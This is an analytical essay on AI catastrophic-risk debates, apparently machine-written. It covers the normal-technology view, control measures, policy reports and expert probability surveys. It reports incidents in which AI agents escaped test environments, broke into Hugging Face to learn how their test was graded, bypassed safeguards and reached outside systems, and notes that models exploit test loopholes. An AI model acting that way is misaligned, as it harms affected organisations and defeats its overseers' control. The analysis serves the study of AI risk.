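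Caution further slows the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades.

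If that's right, societies have much more time to deal with gradual disempowerment than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The economist V. Anantha Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop?*, reports an argument by two *Financial Times* columnists that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes reliable enough to replace workers. An AI accountant that got half its accounts right would be useless. An AI hacker that succeeded half the time, and could make ten independent attempts, would get in at least once with probability

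1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

or 99.9%. Attacks on the same target aren't really independent, since whatever stopped the first attempt may stop the next. But an attacker can also move on to other targets, and no hospital or bank has to adopt the AI for that to happen.

### Audits, access limits and fail-safes

A person who had to approve every decision the grid system made would soon approve them without reading them, or would slow the system so much that a less careful operator did better. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues make a similar one about owners. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that control should come from engineering methods that lie between checking every decision and trusting the AI to behave.

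Under *least privilege*, a rule from computer security, a program can access only what its task requires. The grid system therefore could not access the links the ministry could use to replace it. A circuit breaker would halt the system if it tried to cut off more than a set share of supply, and a fail-safe would return the grid to simple fixed rules. Auditors would examine the system before it went into service and periodically afterwards.

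These measures could have prevented both the rerouted control links and the January disconnection. They would do little to stop the minister who wanted to black out opposition districts, because he could order his staff to remove the measures. Unlike ordinary circuit breakers, they also have to work against a system that may be looking for ways around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo became the leader. Uber, whose car killed a pedestrian, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. They admit that social media went differently because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. After a car crash, regulators can also punish the company, and competitors can learn from the accident.

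The essay leaves out military AI, which the authors say needs a separate analysis. For civilian AI, they compare the risk of accidents to that of nuclear power, which didn't set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did, partly because a country that neglects safety suffers most of the damage itself. The comparison is reasonable for civilian AI, but governments have the strongest motives to abandon precautions when they fear losing a war, so the essay doesn't answer the argument about a race between states.

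Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect tests to expose an AI that misunderstands its instructions long before anyone gives it much authority. For instance, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would immediately be sent back to its designers. Some systems might hide their real goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

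The asteroid example supports doing research more than it supports relaxing. Astronomers took a 2% chance of impact seriously enough to keep measuring, and if the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth, there would have been seven years to act. Nobody knows how much warning there would be of a misaligned superintelligence.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with an essay in their newsletter, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are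 still building and testing a system.

This last admission affects the core of their theory. A year earlier, they had written that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which was why they worried less about the speed of development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so that risk arose before deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their view of control. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. In the new essay, they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment research. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves,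 and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They count the incidents as support for their earlier claim that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, did little serious harm, and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is encouraging, and the incidents resemble the warning shots Carlsmith expects. But OpenAI was slow to notice. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The known incidents may also be unrepresentative, because they would not include agents that hid their traces well.

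Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, concedes less than other sceptics. He thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI, but calls the risk that it will wipe out humanity "a made-up risk". In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan compares it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow and contrasts it with real dangers such as biological warfare. The comparison with aliens is poor because companies are spending billions of dollars to build more powerful AI, and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here. AI could also make biological warfare more likely.

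### Machines with no wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long said that people wrongly attribute their own ambitions to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, among whom high status helped individuals survive and reproduce. AI has no such history, they argued, so it could be extremely intelligent without any desire to rule. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) similarly criticizes the word "rogue" as an unhelpful way of making software sound human.

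LeCun is surely right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power. But the argument for takeover rests instead on instrumental convergence, though philosophers dispute how strong that argument is. Software can also do widespread damage without desiring anything. Azhar's *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (2026) describes the worm that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It only copied itself between machines, but within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

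LeCun also denies that large language models, the technology behind systems like Claude and ChatGPT, will lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path", according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In his view, a system that learns mainly from text doesn't gain the understanding of the physical world that even a young child has. He thinks human-level AI is possible and is working on other ways to build it. If he's right, superintelligence may take longer and work differently, but it could still be dangerous. Language models might also do great harm before then, since taking over a company's network doesn't require a child's understanding of the physical world.

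Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. They found that LeCun's optimism in a 2024 interview rested partly on the expectation that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He expected the assistant to block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

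However, countermeasures can arrive late, as a cure for an engineered disease might. The rapid spread of AI also makes mass destruction easier, even though it makes domination harder.

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The two agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. This was typical of the debate on the podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, but the finding suggests that better evidence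 could settle more of this dispute than a debate about values would.

### Which doubts have lasted

Some earlier doubts about superintelligence were predictions about what AI would be unable to do. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy noted that AI systems made up basic facts and couldn't cope with unfamiliar events. He thought the gains from more data and computing power might soon run out. He also wrote that discoveries credited to AI belonged to the scientists who had put the problems into a form it could handle.

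These points were fair about the systems of 2023, but most of them describe current AI badly. The ARC-AGI-3 test gives a system unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also hard to explain as the result of clever preparation by humans, even though a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

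The 2025 guide made a similar prediction when it said that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that such improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", though he has an interest in saying so. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* still maintains that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on this, because they think the main limits on AI's power are access, laws and human habits. But they concede that they would be more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

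Most of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't depend on how AI scores on benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which revealed little about whether it could practise law. Similarly, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that a ministry would hand its power grid to an AI, or that the AI could seize it. A pseudonymous blogger, theahura (2026), claims in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. Answering that question would settle much of the argument about jobs, but not whether people would let AI have power, the point Narayanan and Kapoor care about most.

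### How precautions could do harm

O'Shaughnessy's warnings about policy don't depend on his technical doubts, whether or not those doubts held up. Governments have limited attention, and he thought fear of superintelligence was using it up. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than any then available, so the products they were already selling were largely exempt. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress that the government license AI, he said the licensing was not aimed at what existing models could do, and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright.

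O'Shaughnessy also worried that licences could shut out small companies and open-source projects, and that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push Washington towards a more dangerous confrontation with China. Another worry was that treating AI as a matter of national security would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no say.

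The charge that these fears distract from everyday harms is only partly convincing. Lawmakers don't seem to have forgotten those harms, since American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024. Systems that were hypothetical in 2023 also now exist. Every leading model is more powerful than the ones the White House commitments left out, and AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, which rules could address. The warning about who gets to decide is more convincing, because meetings about secret capabilities are easy to close to the public.

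Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that some precautions would make a catastrophe more likely. They mainly criticise *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through export controls, licences or bans on publishing a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on such measures. If most of the economy ran on two or three models, a single flaw could expose all of it, as happened when worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models for safety. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training became cheaper, and the companies that kept their access would gain more power.

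Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society harder to damage, an approach they call *resilience*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can still catch the fraud. Companies that sell DNA can screen their orders whether or not the customer used AI. For this reason, they want defenders to have the best AI available.

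Defenders may need both approaches. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos 5 to organisations that protect critical software, restricting access in order to strengthen defence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that restrictions would be counterproductive against hacking unless the balance between attack and defence changed. In their September 2026 essay, they say it is plausible that more capable agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action. They haven't endorsed nonproliferation, but this weakens their case against it.

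Publishing model weights is the hardest case. It spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release a system that no one can control if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now while preparing to change course. But a government that later restricted open models could stop only new releases, because it couldn't recall weights that were already published.

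The most recent full statement of the policy objection is Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were responding to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thinks its hacking and biological risks justify limits on what companies may release. According to Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with them, Narayanan and Kapoor object that extraordinary measures punish anticipated harms rather than ones that have occurred, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

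The last objection is the strongest, because emergency powers are easier to grant than to take back. The first, if applied to everything, would also rule out the tests that regulators already require drug companies to run before anyone has been hurt. With a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, waiting for harm to occur could mean acting too late. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If they stay reluctant, a country that rejected extraordinary measures could end up with very little protection.

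The two camps agree more than they appear to. In November 2025, Kapoor and several co-authors, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, accepted that alignment is unsolved and that safety can't depend on training alone. They called for independent audits, openness from developers and an end to unmonitored self-improvement by AI. They also opposed letting AI control critical systems, such as the power grid, on its own.

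## How policy reports describe the dangers and how likely experts judge them

Governments have to make policy on AI while experts still disagree about it, and one response has been to bring the two camps together. The writing group for the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) included Kapoor, two of the three people who wrote *AI-enabled coups* and two of those who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report's senior advisers included Narayanan, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the drafts.

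People with such different views can agree more easily on what researchers have observed than on what will happen next. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may be stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

### The main documents since 2023

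The earliest of these documents, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper written for the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Although the AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps, the paper gives loss of control its own heading, beside misuse and harms to society. It describes two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more control to AI systems, or the systems might actively reduce human control. The first resembles gradual disempowerment, and the second is the takeover argument.

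The paper, which did not state government policy, called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk" because distrust would deny people the technology's benefits. That is an odd choice for a paper that also discusses humans losing control, but the government hoped AI would raise productivity, so it had reason to present safety as a condition of growth. British MPs still argue this way. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that Britain must spread AI through its economy, that this won't happen if people don't trust the technology, and that recent incidents have damaged trust.

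In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter must assess four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. If an engineer couldn't shut down a model for an afternoon, that would be loss of control under the code but not under the narrower definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, notes that the term also appears in a Californian law and in companies' safety policies, and says policymakers lack a shared,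 usable definition of it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes a takeover more bluntly than the Western documents do. A national standards committee issued the first version in September 2024, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The committee revised the framework a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

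Two more documents followed in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research that scientists want done, so it classifies tasks rather than dangers. It includes assessing the risk of loss of control alongside more routine work, such as evaluating systems and keeping the evaluations secure. In September the Alan Turing Institute published *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*, which, according to Qazinform, names five priority threats: cyberattacks, democratic instability, chemical and biological misuse, misalignment, and loss of meaningful human control. By listing the last two separately, the institute distinguishes a system with the wrong goal from an institution that can no longer supervise its systems, whatever their goals.

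The table compares the five documents that classify the dangers.

| Document | AI it covers | Where deliberate harm goes | Where carelessness goes | How it words likelihood | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | General-purpose models at or beyond the current best | Misuse | Loss of control, and background factors such as weak incentives for safety | Uncertain, and some experts think the risks overstated | More research |
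| EU code of practice, 2025 | The most capable general-purpose models | Weapons, hacking and manipulation | Weapons accidents and loss of control | Developers must make their own estimates | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports by developers |
| China's framework, revised 2025 | AI in general | Mainly risks from applications | Technical flaws, applications and wider social effects | Loss of control is a future possibility | Technical safeguards, oversight and human control |
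| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | General-purpose AI | Malicious use | Malfunctions and systemic risks | Current systems can't yet cause loss of control, and experts disagree about the future | None recommended |
| Turing Institute, September 2026 | Frontier AI, including possible superintelligence | Cyberattacks, democratic instability, chemical and biological misuse | Mainly loss of meaningful human control | "Realistic possibility" | Binding rules, common standards, international testing and more research |

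The same term can also mean different things in different documents. In the EU's law, a "systemic" risk is one that the most capable models pose on a large scale, and loss of control is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and lists loss of control under malfunctions. A policymaker comparing the two might mistake this difference in classification for a disagreement about the danger.

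### One careless decision under three headings

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues has a chapter on malicious use, with sections on criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but no chapter on carelessness. The grid director's decision to give an AI full control before anyone could check its work would fall under several parts of the report. The system's error in the winter storm would be a reliability problem, which is a kind of malfunction. The staff's loss of skill would come closest to the section on risks to human autonomy, which are classed as systemic. The pressure on the director to move quickly would belong in the chapter on managing risks, among the difficulties that institutions face.

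How a danger is classified affects whom people blame. Malicious use suggests a culprit the police can arrest, and a malfunction suggests a faulty product that its developer should have made better. A systemic risk suggests a problem for society as a whole, which may leave nobody in particular responsible for acting. Someone who uses a product recklessly fits none of these categories well. Anyone looking for a malfunction in the Uber crash would examine the car first, but the most important failure was the engineers' decision to switch off its emergency brake.

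The arrangement still has some advantages. An engineer who wants to make a model more reliable doesn't need to know whether the last failure was anyone's fault, and investigators often can't establish what people intended. Bengio and colleagues also limited this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and carelessness long predates AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' separate category for accidents in organisations, however, makes it easier to see that a company's procedures may be at fault.

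The House of Commons committee took a more practical approach, organising much of its report around ten gaps in British regulation. These are in areas such as independent checks of safety claims, controls on how companies train and use models internally, mandatory incident reports, a power to stop dangerous work, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The gaps concern what somebody should have to do, so they apply whichever heading a disaster falls under. For example, when Anthropic's misconfigured tests let its models reach other organisations' computers, a legal duty of containment would have made the company responsible whether or not the models had malfunctioned. The Turing Institute similarly wants verification to cover the people, organisations and processes around a model as well as the model itself.

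The minister who orders blackouts in opposition districts is also hard to place. He is acting maliciously, but he isn't a fraudster, a hacker or a terrorist, and none of the four sections on malicious use is about governments or companies that use AI to seize power. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions the concentration of power, but it has no section of its own. The writers can't have overlooked the danger, because Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, were among them. This may be because a report for governments is an awkward place to discuss what governments might do. Officials who used the contents page as a checklist would prepare for terrorists but not for officials who misuse AI.

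### Whether February's reassurance still holds

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. This was a reasonable summary of the evidence. At the time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Two months earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described tests of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power without help. Several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

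By November, the Commons committee had reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and entered government systems. One of OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to Qazinform. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July.

The definition has two parts, and the Hugging Face attack arguably met only the first. The agents were operating outside anyone's control, because nobody had told them to attack the company and OpenAI didn't know they were doing it. But OpenAI could regain control once it knew what had happened, because the agents had no means of stopping it from containing them. On a strict reading, then, the statement from February still holds after the events of 2026.

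It is now less reassuring, however. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to get out of its test environment, avoid detection, obtain computing power and survive attempts to remove it. The agents of 2026 have got out of test environments and made clumsy attempts to avoid detection, but they haven't shown that they could do the rest against determined opposition. Recovery may also be harder with systems in wide use than with agents on a developer's own machines. The Turing Institute calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor rather than proven engineering, and says scientists still have to find out whether people could shut down deployed systems safely.

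The original statement by Bengio and colleagues that current systems lacked the necessary abilities also relied partly on tests. Yet they themselves warned that models had become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. It would have been safer to write that nobody had yet found those abilities.

The AI Security Institute has become more worried. Its December 2025 report described humanity's loss of control as a "hypothetical" scenario that was uncertain but that many experts took seriously. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

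### What a "realistic possibility" means

The institute also wrote in the letter, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities *could* outpace people's ability to oversee them. This sentence is harder to interpret, because people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 80% could both sign it. The statement about safety techniques is more useful because a critic can test it by producing the missing evidence.

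Official writers often choose words that commit them to very little. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. That is honest, but it doesn't help readers decide which to plan for. The House of Lords Library reports that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, raised the danger of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and added that he wasn't forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises the country to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, but doesn't forecast one.

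Experiments have shown that people attach very different numbers to the same description of likelihood. British intelligence analysts therefore use a yardstick that links each term to an approximate probability, so readers know what the analysts mean by it.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
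| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. They discourage people from arguing about whether something has a 36% or a 37% chance of happening.

The Turing Institute's statement that there is a "realistic possibility" of superintelligence within five years would therefore mean a chance of 40% to 50% if the institute was using the yardstick. It may well have known the yardstick, since it has a research centre for national security. But the phrase is also ordinary English for something that people shouldn't dismiss, and neither Qazinform nor NDTV reports a number. The institute also wrote of a "broad consensus" on the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk in the short to medium term. The surveys below show no consensus that a catastrophe is almost as likely as not, so the phrase must have its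 looser meaning in at least that sentence. It would therefore be unwise to put a number on the statement about superintelligence.

News reports can change the meaning further. NDTV said it was a "realistic possibility" that humans might lose control of superintelligent machines within five years. In the sentence NDTV quotes, the institute applies those words only to the emergence of such machines. It treats loss of control separately, saying that control could disappear if AI systems devise strategies that institutions can't evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond.

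According to the institute, the critical point comes when people can keep their authority over AI only by accepting slower decisions or worse measured performance. The grid director reached that point when the system began to outperform her staff. From then on, each month she insisted on human checks would have made the grid look worse in her annual report.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

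The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey that asks AI researchers about catastrophe. In October 2023 it contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results.

The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A different group gave a median 10% chance that people's failure to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome. The more specific question probably made a disaster easier to imagine. The researchers' answers should therefore count as rough impressions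 rather than calculations.

The average answers were much higher than the medians, at 14% to 19% depending on the question, because some researchers gave very large numbers. Campaigners can therefore truthfully cite an average risk of about one in six, and sceptics can reply that half the researchers put it at 5% or less. About two thirds of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but many of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

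Researchers changed their minds about the timing much faster than about the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% and 10%. If researchers had based their risk estimates on their other beliefs, a 13-year shift in the arrival date should probably have changed those estimates.

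People who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work Bengio and colleagues drew on for their scenarios, compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In its 2022 tournament, participants estimated various risks, exchanged arguments for months and could revise their answers. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

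The superforecasters' record is mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it may not be much help in judging their forecasts for 2100. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached it in 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less about the speed of progress, but it doesn't mean they were wrong about extinction by a similar factor, because someone could expect rapid progress and still think people would survive it.

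Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a related study of the public, the institute asked some people for a percentage and others for odds, with examples of very unlikely events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was a few per cent in the first group and less than one in a million in the second. Most people have no settled view about such numbers. Experts' answers may also depend on wording, though probably less.

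These studies cover different periods, so it helps to convert the answers to a common one. If the risk were the same in every decade, a probability p over T years would correspond to a risk per decade of

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(10/T)

The table applies this to the questions that have a time limit.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | – |
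| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The risk would presumably be highest around the time superintelligence arrived, so nobody really expects it to be constant. The conversion only keeps a large probability over a long period from looking more alarming than a smaller one over a short period.

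None of these questions distinguishes between the three routes. A researcher who feared an engineered pandemic and one who feared a machine takeover could both answer 5%, although they would want different government policies. The question about failure to control AI comes closest to the first route, but it would also cover cases where people carelessly handed over control. All these answers predate the incidents of 2026.

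### Personal estimates

The probability estimates in newspapers usually come from individuals. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. NDTV reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former colleague, who had warned that it could happen by the end of this decade.

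Hubinger's estimate is considerably higher than the lower end of Hinton's, although the percentages are similar, because it covers a shorter period. At a constant rate, Hinton's range corresponds to about 3.5% to 7% per decade. Even the bottom of that range is seven times the median researcher's figure in the 2023 survey.

Alex Turner's estimate of a year to eighteen months is sometimes listed beside these figures, but it concerns when superintelligence might arrive. Someone could accept it and still think the risk of extinction is low. MIRI's and Carlsmith's figures aren't directly comparable with Hinton's or Hubinger's, because of the conditions attached to them.

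Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered his public estimate because other well-informed people disagreed. This is sensible, but it means that combining public estimates can count the same opinions twice, since some experts have already adjusted their estimates towards other people's.

Individual estimates are also a poor guide to what experts in general believe, because journalists rarely write about a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1%, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose careers in alignment. This doesn't show that Hubinger is wrong. He has seen much more of Anthropic's models than any superforecaster has, which is evidence the surveys don't include.

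A risk's place on an official scale depends heavily on the period as well. Britain's National Risk Register, which ranks civil emergencies, gives accidental disasters one of five likelihood scores according to their chance of happening within five years. If Hubinger's 10% per decade were constant, the chance in five years would be

1 − 0.9⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, just inside the second-highest of the five bands. The median researcher's 5% over a century would be about 0.26%, in the second-lowest. On the intelligence yardstick, the same 5% is a "remote chance", a phrase that would normally lead an official to turn the page. The yardstick measures only likelihood, though, and an official should care far more about a remote chance of extinction than about a remote chance of a bad harvest.

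### Why the estimates are so far apart

LeCun has called an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid strike that wipes out humanity, while Yampolskiy puts its probability above 99%. Better wording won't resolve a disagreement that large. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, traced such disagreements mainly to differences in forecasts and in beliefs about cause and effect, and measured how much each contributed.

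The researchers paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. This produced 9,182 pairs, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The language models could identify incompatible premises in nearly all of those. The researchers then separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement. Four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, depend on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

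Across the pairs, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Values accounted for 11% and definitions for about 4%. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people, while optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

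A simple example shows how such a disagreement can lead to wildly different estimates. Suppose two experts both expect ten serious failures of control this century. One thinks that people will recover from each with a probability of 99.9%, because AI improves slowly and other AI systems will help. The other thinks that the probability is 90%, because AI improves quickly and hides its intentions. If the failures are independent, the first expert's estimate of the chance of a permanent loss of control is

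1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or 1%, and the second's is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. They could agree about every incident so far, because no failure has yet been serious enough to show which of them is right about recovery.

The finding about values is somewhat uncertain because podcast guests often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values from the rest of what each speaker said. Two people can also agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about how much risk of it is acceptable in return for cures and economic growth. That disagreement might not appear in an argument about whether extinction will happen, but it matters a great deal when a government decides what to do.

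Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier study that reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the probability of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to arrive and to change the world, and that people would have time to respond, but they didn't think it was safe.

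## Whether misaligned systems would seek power, and what today's systems show

Forecasters who put the danger at 0.1% and those who put it at 25% disagree partly about what a misaligned superintelligence would want. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain power, supports the more worried group. Several philosophers doubt that it can support a prediction of catastrophe. For years both sides argued mainly from hypothetical machines and simple game-playing programs. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a more concrete case, because investigators could read what OpenAI's agents wrote while carrying it out.

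### Wanting power and wanting it at any price

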